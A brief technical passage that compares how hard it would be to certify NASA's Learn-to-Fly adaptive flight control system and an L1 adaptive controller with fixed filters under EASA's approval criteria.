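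NASA's Learn-to-Fly system would be difficult to approve by EASA's criteria because it has no frozen version to examine. An L1 controller with fixed filters and a linear update rule would be easier because engineers can analyse it as a fixed controller.
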